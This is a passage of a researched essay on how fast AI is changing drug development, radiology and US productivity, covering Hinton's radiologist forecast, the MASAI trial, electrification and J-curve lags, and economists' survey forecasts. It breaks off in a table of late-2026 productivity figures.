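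Slow experiments are one obstacle to faster discovery. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so a biologist cannot check an idea as quickly as software can check a mathematical proof. Amodei expects AI to reduce the number of slow steps by designing better experiments and inventing better instruments. AlphaFold removed one such step by replacing months of work with a free prediction, yet drug research on the newly predicted proteins did not visibly increase in the next three years. This is only weak evidence against Amodei's forecast, because AlphaFold predicts structures but not what each protein does in a disease, and he has in mind AI that could do both.

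Poor data on human disease may be harder to overcome. Researchers have the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins but much less information about what goes wrong in a living patient, and results in mice often don't carry over to people. IntuitionLabs reports that the chemist Derek Lowe thinks the main problems are choosing targets and predicting toxicity in people, and that AI has largely not solved them. The phase II results so far fit this view. More capable AI might get more out of the existing data, but researchers can probably answer some questions only by treating people and measuring what happens.

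Trials also take time to recruit patients and follow them. Amodei replies that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly, so it takes many patients to tell whether they work at all. The number of patients that a trial needs is roughly proportional to

(σ/Δ)²

where σ measures how much patients' results vary and Δ is the average difference that the drug makes. If a trial needs 320 patients to detect a certain effect, it needs only 80 to detect one twice as large. The benefit may also show sooner. Patients on zasocitinib began to do better than those on the older drug within about eight weeks.

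Stronger drugs would help less with safety testing. If 80 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the trial has ruled out (with 95% confidence) only rates above about 4%. Ruling out rarer side effects requires larger trials, and Takeda's phase III results for zasocitinib cover nearly 3,000 patients. Some harms also take years to appear, however well the drug works.

Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* points out that once trials begin, regulators let a company adjust the dose, the choice of patients and the trial design, but not the molecule. It concludes that AI companies can do little for drugs already in trials. That may be too pessimistic, because choosing patients who are likely to respond could raise the success rate. But a company that switches to a much better molecule has to start again at phase I.

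Governments can speed up trials and approval. Hill and Stein describe saquinavir, the first of an important class of HIV drugs. Biologists published the structure of its target in 1989, and the FDA approved the drug in 1995. Accelerated reviews during the AIDS epidemic had cut the usual 10 to 15 years to 6. Amodei points to the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators authorised within a year. In both emergencies, patients and governments accepted unusual risks, and researchers could see fairly quickly whether the product worked. A similar reform for all drugs would roughly double the speed of development, a large gain but far short of tenfold.

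### LEAP's forecasts for 2040

The experts on the LEAP panel mostly expect slower progress than Amodei does. Murphy and colleagues asked them how likely the panel would be to choose each of three scenarios in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. On average, they gave a 23% chance to the "rapid" scenario, which is closest to the claims of AI company leaders, and a 28% chance to a "slow" scenario in which AI improves little beyond its 2025 level.

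In its survey on AI and scientific discovery, the panel also forecast what share of sales revenue from recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. A quarter of the experts expected more than half, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

The question counts only drugs that companies discover with AI methods available after 2022. On a strict reading, this excludes both rentosertib, which was already in trials in 2021, and zasocitinib. If a drug takes 9.8 years from start to approval, the drugs that count would have to come from projects that begin between 2023 and about 2030. That leaves enough time for many approvals, but not for several rounds of learning from failed trials.

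Part of the disagreement may be about what "AI-discovered" means. If nearly every drug company uses AI by 2030, someone could count most new drugs in 2040 as AI-discovered even if AI had made little difference to them. Measuring by revenue also makes the answer depend heavily on a few successful drugs. Some analysts expect zasocitinib's sales to reach $5 billion a year if regulators approve it for several diseases. The older drug with the same target, which the FDA approved in 2022, earned only $291 million last year.

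## Radiology since 2016

Hospitals have used software to help read some medical images since the late 1990s. Much of the work of radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, is finding patterns in digital images, so in 2016 radiology looked like one of the first professions that AI would replace.

### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, told a Toronto conference on the business uses of machine learning that "people should stop training radiologists now." According to Data Skeptic, he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling. According to *An evaluation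 of information online on artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, the investor Vinod Khosla said in 2017 that the radiologist's role would be obsolete in five years.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted a capability, that AI would read scans better than radiologists by 2021, or by 2026 at the latest. His advice depends on a second forecast, about the effect on jobs, that hospitals would soon need few new radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what AI could do, but not on how many radiologists hospitals would need.

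Radiologists in the United States train for about five years after medical school. If American hospitals had followed the advice and taken no trainees from 2017, by 2026 they would have lost five classes of about 1,100 radiologists each, or roughly one in seven of their radiologists.

In 2025 Hinton said that he had meant his forecast to cover only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*). He has also said that his timeline was too short by a factor of about three (Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*), which would turn five years into 15 and move the forecast date to 2031.

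In June 2026, Hinton called his prediction about radiologists a bad one in an interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He had not expected cheaper scans to lead to so many more of them. He had also based his picture of the job on a former student who disliked people and only read scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he gave no date and doesn't know whether there will be more or fewer radiologists.

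### AI against radiologists

In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. If that result is enough to fulfil the capability forecast, the forecast came true four years early. But pneumonia is one of hundreds of things a radiologist looks for, and good results on a fixed set of images often don't carry over to hospitals.

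Breast screening had already shown that software that helps radiologists in trials may not help them in clinics. In trials in the 1990s, radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) more accurately with early cancer-detection software, and the FDA approved such software in 1998. A later study of 430,000 mammograms from ordinary clinics found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group found 68% without them. Many in the first group seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that the breast was healthy.

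The Swedish MASAI trial is much better evidence because it tested modern AI in routine screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women, who were randomly assigned to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether a mammogram needed one reader or two.

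| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that, with AI support, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening detected 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have caused harm. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better test, because screening missed them or they grew quickly. The difference between the groups in these cancers could be due to chance, but the trial shows that the AI group was unlikely to be much worse off on this measure.

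A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial compares radiologists who have AI with radiologists who don't. A November 2026 study by Aidoc, which sells AI for hospitals, makes the same comparison. Aidoc's new system, First Read, drafts a whole report instead of looking for one disease. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports that independent specialists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports were written with the system. Even a very good result would show only that radiologists write better reports with AI's help.

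AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now, but argues that AI is not ready to do so at any scale. By Hinton's later deadline, AI could beat radiologists at many single tasks, but these trials do not show that AI alone could do better on everything a radiologist reads in a day.

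### Jobs, pay and training posts

The effect forecast was much further off.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists, US | About 34,200 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people, US | 11.1 (2010) | 11.5 (2022) |
| Average pay, US | About $350,000 (2015) | $520,000 (2025) |
| New training posts in diagnostic radiology, US | 1,132 (2022) | 1,241 (2026) |
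| Applicants for those posts, US | 2,014 (2023) | 1,741 (2026) |
| Consultant radiologists, UK (full-time equivalent) | About 3,600 (2020) | 4,396 (2025) |
| Applicants per training post, UK | 4 (2013) | 11 (2025) |

The American headcounts come from a Yale study reported in Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*, the pay figures from Mousa, and the training figures from RT Medical. The British figures come from the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. An economist quoted by Fortune estimates that the number of American radiologists has grown by about 10% in the ten years since Hinton spoke. Some hospitals added radiologists much faster. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

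Headcount is a poor test of demand because the number of training posts limits how many radiologists there can be. If hospitals needed fewer radiologists, pay and vacancies would probably fall first. Mousa reports that vacancy rates in 2025 were the highest ever. Pay rose by 48% over a decade while American consumer prices rose by a little over a third, so real pay rose by about a tenth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives a higher average pay for 2025, $571,000.

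The Royal College of Radiologists, which represents radiologists, estimates that the UK has 2,313 fewer consultants than it needs, a shortfall of 32%. This is an estimate of need, not a count of vacancies, and 38% of departments froze recruitment at some point in 2025 because money was short. Hospitals' spending is stronger evidence that they had more work than their staff could do. They spent £362 million on overtime, temporary staff and outside companies to get scans read, enough to pay more than 3,000 consultants.

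### Why radiologists kept their jobs

Mousa's first explanation is that the tools are narrow. Most look for a single finding in one kind of image, such as lung nodules on a chest CT scan. The FDA has cleared over 700 radiology models, but about 60% deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

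Models also tend to do worse in new hospitals, where the scanners and patients are different. Accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points. Of the 2024 models whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

Approval rules add to the delay. If a doctor will still read the scan, a company only has to show the FDA that its tool is as good as those already on sale. A tool that works alone must also detect and reject images it can't handle, such as blurry ones. Companies need new approval when they retrain a model, so the products in hospitals usually lag behind the best research.

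Liability gives hospitals another reason to keep a doctor involved. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and a software fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Many insurance policies therefore cover only scans that a doctor has reviewed. Issue Number One (2026) reports that emergency and primary care doctors also order extra scans to reduce their own legal risk, which increases the amount of work.

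Payment rules have both encouraged and discouraged the use of software to read scans. From 2001, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, paid radiologists $7 extra for each mammogram they read with detection software. By 2010 radiologists used it for about 74% of mammograms, even though it did not find more cancer in ordinary clinics. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. Today, a hospital that wanted AI to read scans on its own would have to seek exceptions to normal billing rules, so the savings would have to justify the effort.

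Reading scans is also only one of a radiologist's tasks. Radiologists advise other doctors, plan and supervise scans, and teach, so software that automated all the reading would not automate the job. Estimates of the share of their time spent reading range from 36%, in a 2012 study of three hospitals, to 48%, in the Royal College's census. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) uses 67%, but that figure includes performing the scans. Reading is nearly the whole job for some radiologists, however, including the roughly 10% of British consultants who now work mainly for companies that report scans remotely.

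AI has not made reading images much faster so far. Of the British departments that use AI to help interpret them, 13% say AI reduced their workload and 15% say AI increased it. Langlotz, a former president of the Radiological Society of North America, explains in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that radiologists have to check every detection to find the false ones.

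When radiologists can read scans faster, doctors order more of them. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Mousa found that no radiologists lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, scans per insured American rose by 60%, partly because doctors no longer had to wait three days for a result.

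### If AI halves reading time

Suppose AI halves the time it takes to read a scan, and radiologists now spend 48% of their time reading. Let V be the number of scans as a multiple of today's number, and suppose that the rest of the job grows in step with it. The total work, as a multiple of today's, is

W = V × (0.52 + 0.48/2) = 0.76 × V

Work falls by 24% at first, and returns to its old level once V reaches 1/0.76, or 1.32. How soon this happens depends on how fast the number of scans grows:

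| Growth in scans per year | Basis | Years until work is back to today's level |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | Complex scans in England, latest year | 3 |
| 5.9% | Average for complex scans, 2020 to 2025 | 5 |
| 0.7% | American forecast for CT to 2055 | 37 to 39 |

The last row uses a forecast from the American College of Radiology's *Crossing the Finish Line* that CT scans will increase by 25% by 2055. The claim that growing demand will protect radiologists therefore depends on recent growth continuing. If the rest of the job did not grow with the number of scans, scans would have to double before radiologists were as busy as they are now, which would take 12 years at 5.9% annual growth.

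Langlotz made a more detailed forecast for the United States, dividing the job into tasks and estimating how 15 uses of AI would affect each one over five years. In the forecast, radiologists' hours fall by 33%, with a range of 14% to 49%. Most of the saving comes from AI drafting reports, which makes reading 20% faster, and from AI handling half of mammograms and 40% of plain X-rays without a radiologist. Langlotz had to estimate many of the inputs by judgement because there was little evidence for them.

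Langlotz expects growth in scans to more than offset the saving, but by the forecast's own numbers the two are close. Offsetting a 33% saving requires 49% more scans. CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled in the past decade, which implies about 41% more in five years, and simpler scans may not grow as fast. But Langlotz also thinks 33% is near the upper end of what will happen, because many hospitals will adopt these tools late or not at all. If the true saving is 25%, a third more scans would cancel it.

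### Reading without a doctor

Regulators have begun to allow AI to read some images alone. One of the first such systems was IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. To address the liability problem, its maker promises to compensate clinics for the software's errors if the clinics follow the instructions. In 2022 the European Union cleared ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays without a radiologist (The Verge, *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*).

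In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European certification for AI that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram that the system does not classify as clearly normal, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Vara also monitors each site and returns all reading to radiologists if the results move outside set limits. More than 60% of Germany's screening programme already uses the company's software in some form, but Vara does not expect programmes to adopt the autonomous version immediately.

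Letting AI clear some mammograms alone may save only a modest number of extra readings at first. If two radiologists read each of 100 mammograms, they do 200 readings. MASAI's method cut readings by 44%, which would leave about 112, with a radiologist still looking at every image. If AI cleared half of the mammograms alone and two radiologists read each of the others, there would be 100 readings. Programmes would save many more readings if they also used a single radiologist for most of the mammograms that AI didn't clear.

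The United States is further behind on general systems. In June the FDA gave Aidoc's First Read a "breakthrough" designation for chest X-rays, according to *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). The designation is not an approval, and First Read only drafts a preliminary report.

### A lasting limit or a delay?

For most of the decade since 2016, radiologists had hundreds of separate AI tools that each answered one question and needed a doctor to check the answer. Gans argues that if AI were about to replace professionals, radiologists should have been among the first to go, so other professions can be more confident because radiologists are thriving. This argument assumes that radiologists have already faced AI that could do their work. Their experience with single-question tools is little evidence of what a system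 that can read any scan would do.

The radiology case is mainly evidence about delays. More general models could remove the first two obstacles, narrow tools and poor results in new hospitals. Approval, insurance and payment depend on institutions, which can change their rules once the evidence is good enough, as the certification of Vara suggests. The rules will probably change slowly, and for the easiest images first. Professions without licences or malpractice insurers may have less time to adjust.

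The strongest argument for a lasting limit is that radiologists do more than read scans. Even if AI did all the reading, the formula above would give W = 0.52 × V, so radiologists would still have about half of today's work, and growth in V of 5.9% a year would restore the rest in about 11 years. That assumes AI never learns to plan scans or advise other doctors, which seems doubtful over such a long period. Patients and doctors may still want a person to take responsibility for a diagnosis, but that might require far fewer radiologists than there are today.

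Report drafting may give the first sign of a larger effect. In 2025, 11% of British departments, probably fewer than 20, used AI to draft reports, and 24% of those said it had reduced their workload. That was the best result for any use of AI in the census, though it amounts to only four or five departments.

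## Productivity in the US economy

Economists measure an economy's efficiency by labour productivity, the value of what people produce per hour of work. The figure is an average over all workers, from programmers to roofers, so AI could transform one occupation and barely change the average.

Even a very useful capability may take years to raise output per hour. At first few people use it, and only for some of their tasks. Firms then have to spend time and money reorganising to benefit from the time it saves, and they cannot sell this work. Electric motors and computers spread for many years before economists could see their effects in national productivity figures.

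### Electric motors and rebuilt factories

Thomas Edison built power stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and within about two years electric motors were driving factory machinery, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* But American factories were slow to switch to electric power. The figures up to 1904 in this table come from economic historian Paul David's *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), and the later ones come from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003).

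| Year | Electricity's share of factory power |
|---|---|
| About 1890 | Well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The first firms to electrify mostly kept this layout and used each motor to turn a shaft for a group of machines, which changed little about how people worked. The larger gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, they could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order that materials moved through the plant. They could also alter one department without stopping the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that getting more output from the same equipment and labour mattered more than saving energy.

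Firms had good reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, so replacing them early would have lost money, and electricity from utilities became much cheaper only from about 1914. Many firms built new plants in the 1920s, when investment conditions were good. Total factor productivity (output relative to both labour and capital) in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

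The productivity surge began 38 years after Edison's power stations opened, but electricity was not its only cause. The United States had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. David and Wright argue that employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, which also raised productivity. The lag from electricity alone is therefore hard to estimate.

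David had argued since 1989 that computers would follow a similar path. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David replied that it was too early to expect much, since computers had spread through American business by the late 1980s only about as far as electricity had spread through factories at the start of the century. David gave no date, so nobody can score his forecast precisely, but its direction was right. Goldman Sachs' *What the booms in electricity and internet show about AI* dates the productivity boom from computers to 1996–2005.

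### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may come from the way statisticians measure productivity. A firm that adopts a new technology has to train staff, redesign its processes and organise its data. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, call this work intangible investment. It creates something valuable, as building a warehouse does, but national statistics mostly leave such investment out.

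Economists usually calculate growth in total factor productivity by subtraction:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

Early on, statisticians understate output growth because they don't count the new processes as output. Later, they understate capital growth because they don't count the finished processes as capital, so they attribute any extra output the processes make possible entirely to productivity. Measured productivity therefore first dips below its true path and then rises above it, roughly in a J shape.

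Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $20 million of goods a year. For one year, ten of them redesign the firm's work around AI, and the other 90 produce $18 million. Measured productivity falls by 10%. If the new design is worth the $2 million of lost output, true productivity has not changed. The next year, all 100 employees return to production and make $22 million of goods, 10% more than before the redesign. Measured productivity rises by 22%, although the true gain is 10%.

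Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate the missing investment from share prices in *The Productivity J-Curve*. If a firm buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by much more than that, they attribute the difference to intangible investment made alongside the computers. They find that counting the intangibles linked to computer hardware and software would put US total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. The method depends on investors valuing firms correctly, so it would be risky to use during an AI boom, when inflated share prices would be counted as intangible investment.

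### Goldman Sachs's estimate for computers

In July 2026 Elsie Peng, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, compared industries over time to estimate how long computers took to raise productivity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports the results and measures the equivalent period for AI from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022.

| Effect on productivity | Years after launch | Personal computers | AI on the same schedule |
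|---|---|---|---|
| Small drag | 0 to 4 | 1981–1985 | 2022–2026 |
| First statistically significant gain | 8 | 1989 | 2030 |
| Largest effect, about 0.6 percentage points | 12 | 1993 | 2034 |
| Visible in national data | 15 | 1996 | 2037 |

The dates depend on the year from which the lag is counted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues place Solow's 1987 remark about two decades into the computer era, and counting from the start of that era would make the lag to 1996 almost 30 years instead of 15. Lags may also be getting shorter, since the lag was 38 years for electricity and 15 for personal computers. If it shrank again in the same proportion, AI's effect would be visible after about six years, in 2028. Two cases are far too few to establish a trend, but Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP* forecast a measurable effect on US output from a similar date, 2027.

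Peng found that reorganisation was the largest cause of the delay. For each dollar firms spent on computer and communications hardware, they needed to spend at least $1.70 on intangibles (software, data systems and new ways of working). Firms did not greatly increase their spending on reorganisation until the mid-1990s. The industries that put the most into redesigning their work gained the most, and they were not always the first to buy computers.

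Firms are buying AI hardware faster than they bought computer hardware at the same stage of the computer boom, but they seem to be reorganising more slowly. An Atlanta Fed survey implies about $280 billion of AI-related intangible spending in 2026. According to MacroBusiness' *AI productivity boom commences* (2026), Goldman puts annual AI-related investment at $360 billion above its 2022 level. Together, these estimates imply about 80 cents of intangible spending per dollar of investment, less than half of Peng's ratio. The true gap is probably smaller, because the $360 billion includes software, which Peng counts as intangible.

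Some employees are also resisting AI. In an April survey of 2,400 office workers, 29% admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, though one of the firms behind the survey sells AI.

### The economists' survey

Economic models give widely different estimates of how much AI will raise productivity. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, because most of the tasks it can help with are low in value or hard to automate reliably. The OECD expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it.

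Karger and colleagues therefore surveyed people between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they invited completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to responses from underrepresented groups, which made little difference to the results.

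Everyone considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It does half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI does almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
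- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does the work of any freelance programmer, paralegal or clerk, and shortens years of research to months or days.

The scenarios specify what AI can do but not how widely it is adopted. To meet them, AI has to do each task as cheaply and reliably as people do. AI does not yet meet this standard on METR's week-long coding tasks, which it fails about half the time.

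On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical, giving the slow scenario 45.0% and the rapid one 12.6%.

The next table shows median forecasts of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), averaged over the five years before each date. "AI experts" combines the company employees and the policy researchers.

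| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall forecasts are close to the recent rate of 2.4%, though the economists' figure for 2030 is higher than eight of nine forecasts by governments, banks and other institutions. Growth of 3.5% would double the economy in 20 years instead of 28. That rate would be fast for a rich country today, but the United States averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973. Every group's median was far below the 30% growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

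The main measure of employment was the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The economists' median forecast was 61.0% for 2030 and 58.3% for 2050. Under rapid AI progress, it was 59.3% and 55.0%. Much of the decline would happen anyway as the population ages. To estimate AI's part, Karger and colleagues compared the 2050 forecast under rapid progress with the one under slow progress, which was 59.2%. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people out of 270 million adults, which they round to 10 million lost jobs.

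The economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 under rapid AI progress, compared with 5% in their overall forecast. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Much of the job loss the economists expected would not count as unemployment, because the unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work.

The economists' most common reason for expecting powerful AI to raise growth so little was that it would spread slowly and unevenly, and they often cited electricity, cars or personal computers as examples. They also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

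### Why the economists disagree

A forecaster may expect slow growth because they think AI will remain limited, or because they think even very capable AI will have limited effects. Karger and colleagues separated these two views by splitting up the variance (the spread) of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
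| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Almost all the disagreement is therefore about what AI will do to the economy. This contradicts Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mainly disagree about how capable AI will become.

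The economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, but this has little effect on expected growth because they think growth would differ little between the scenarios. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more, a gap of about 13 percentage points. Their median growth forecasts were 2.0% for the slow scenario, 2.6% for the moderate one and 3.3% for the rapid one. With these medians, moving 13 points of probability from either of the other scenarios to the rapid one raises expected growth by less than 0.2 percentage points. The economists' forecasts for growth under rapid progress varied by more than this, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%.

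This result has a weakness because each scenario covers a wide range of capabilities. If one economist imagines AI that only just meets the definition of the rapid scenario and another imagines superintelligence, they would give different growth forecasts, and the method would treat the difference as a disagreement about economics. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn answers towards them. Karger and colleagues mention both problems but think the first had a limited effect.

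More recent evidence fits their conclusion. In February 2026 the LEAP panel gave rapid progress a higher chance than the survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were about the same. Neither group had seen the mathematical proofs or the evidence of faster AI research that came later in the year.

### From hours saved to output per hour

The survey's forecasts of AI use allow a rough estimate of the gain in productivity. If AI assists a share h of all working hours and saves a share s of the time in those hours, then

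gain in output per hour ≈ h × s

In slides for a World Bank conference, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that generative AI produced a productivity gain of 0.125% to 0.875%. About 40% of American adults were using it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. His estimate implies that AI saves a quarter of the time in the hours when people use it.

Karger and colleagues use an estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35% of American working hours in 2024. If AI saved 25% of the time in those hours, the productivity gain would be about 0.8%. The next table applies the same saving to the economists' forecasts for 2030.

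| Forecast for 2030 | Hours assisted | Total gain | Added to growth per year since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow scenario | 8.0% | 2.0% | 0.2 points |
| Overall | 10.1% | 2.5% | 0.3 points |
| Moderate scenario | 12.9% | 3.2% | 0.4 points |
| Rapid scenario | 24.2% | 6.1% | 0.9 points |

The annual gain is the increase since 2024 divided by six. In the overall forecast, for example, it is (2.5 − 0.8)/6, or about 0.3 percentage points. If AI saved half of the time instead of a quarter, every gain in the table would double.

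The economists seem to expect a larger effect than this. They forecast labour productivity growth of 3.2% a year under rapid progress and 2.0% under slow progress, a difference of 1.2 points, compared with 0.7 in the table. AI would have to save about 44% of the time to produce a 1.2-point difference from these hours. The economists may also expect gains that the formula leaves out, such as better products from faster research.

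The formula assumes that people use the time they save to produce something. If they spend half of it checking the AI's work or taking longer breaks, the gain halves. The gain would be larger because AI assists many well-paid workers, whose hours produce more than average. The formula stops working if agents do whole jobs by themselves, because they then add output without assisting anyone.

Even a real gain of 0.3 points a year could fail to show up in the statistics for a while because of the J-curve. The $280 billion that firms are spending on AI-related intangibles is about 0.9% of GDP. If that spending started from almost nothing in 2022 and the statistics missed all of it, they would have understated growth by about 0.2 points a year. This is an upper limit, because official figures count some of the spending, such as purchased software.

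### The case that diffusion sets the pace

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that better AI will not remove most of these delays. People benefit from AI when they use it, and much of what limits its use lies outside the AI. Companies have to turn a capable model into a reliable product, users have to learn when to trust it, and organisations and laws have to change. The paper compares the changes in organisations and laws to the rebuilding of factories for electricity.

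*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* distinguishes deployment, which gives people access to AI, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

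They also argue that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while the slow parts depend on regulation or coordination. American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though its drawbacks are obvious. Competition can also cancel out the gains. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write twice as many documents, their output doubles, but their clients are no better off.

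Kapoor and Narayanan say that the world in 2027 will be much like it was in 2025. They do not say what would count against this prediction, so it is hard to score. By late 2026 mathematics had already changed quite a lot, but the economy, their main subject, had not.

One objection is that AI spreads through devices people already own, which helps explain why mathematicians took it up so quickly. The guide says that instant deployment removes one obstacle and probably makes diffusion slightly faster, but that habits and organisations still change slowly. Mathematicians' quick adoption fits both views, because they can use AI without asking anyone. Adoption in banks or hospitals is a better test of the objection, and radiologists' experience so far supports Kapoor and Narayanan.

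Critics can also cite the AI Futures Project's finding that the revenue of leading AI companies had exceeded what its own fast scenario predicted. Revenue is better evidence of use than the number of users, but AI revenue is still small relative to the economy. US output is about $33 trillion a year, so $100 billion of AI revenue equals only 0.3% of it, and some of that revenue comes from other countries. Firms may also be paying for experiments they later abandon.

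The most serious objection is that agents could do much of the reorganising themselves. They could connect old databases, rewrite software, document how a department works and train its staff. By Peng's ratio, every dollar of hardware required another $1.70 of intangible spending, for a total of $2.70. If agents halved the intangible spending, the total would fall by almost a third, to $1.85. Agents might also shorten the decade or more that firms took to start reorganising around computers. Electricity and computers are less reliable guides to AI because no earlier technology could help with its own adoption in this way.

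Agents do not yet seem able to redesign a company unaided. None of the models in Epoch AI's November trial met its standard for employees, and a redesign probably takes more judgement than the trial's tasks. Managers would still have to agree on the changes, persuade their staff and renegotiate contracts.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that improving AI's design cannot remove obstacles that lie outside it, even if AI improves itself. But they add in a footnote that their whole argument may be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. When they wrote the guide in 2025, they thought researchers were far from achieving this. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic makes that view harder to defend.

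### Growth, productivity and jobs in late 2026

The latest national figures look good for productivity and weak for jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, covers businesses outside farming:

| Measure, third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| Output per hour, annual rate | 4.9% |
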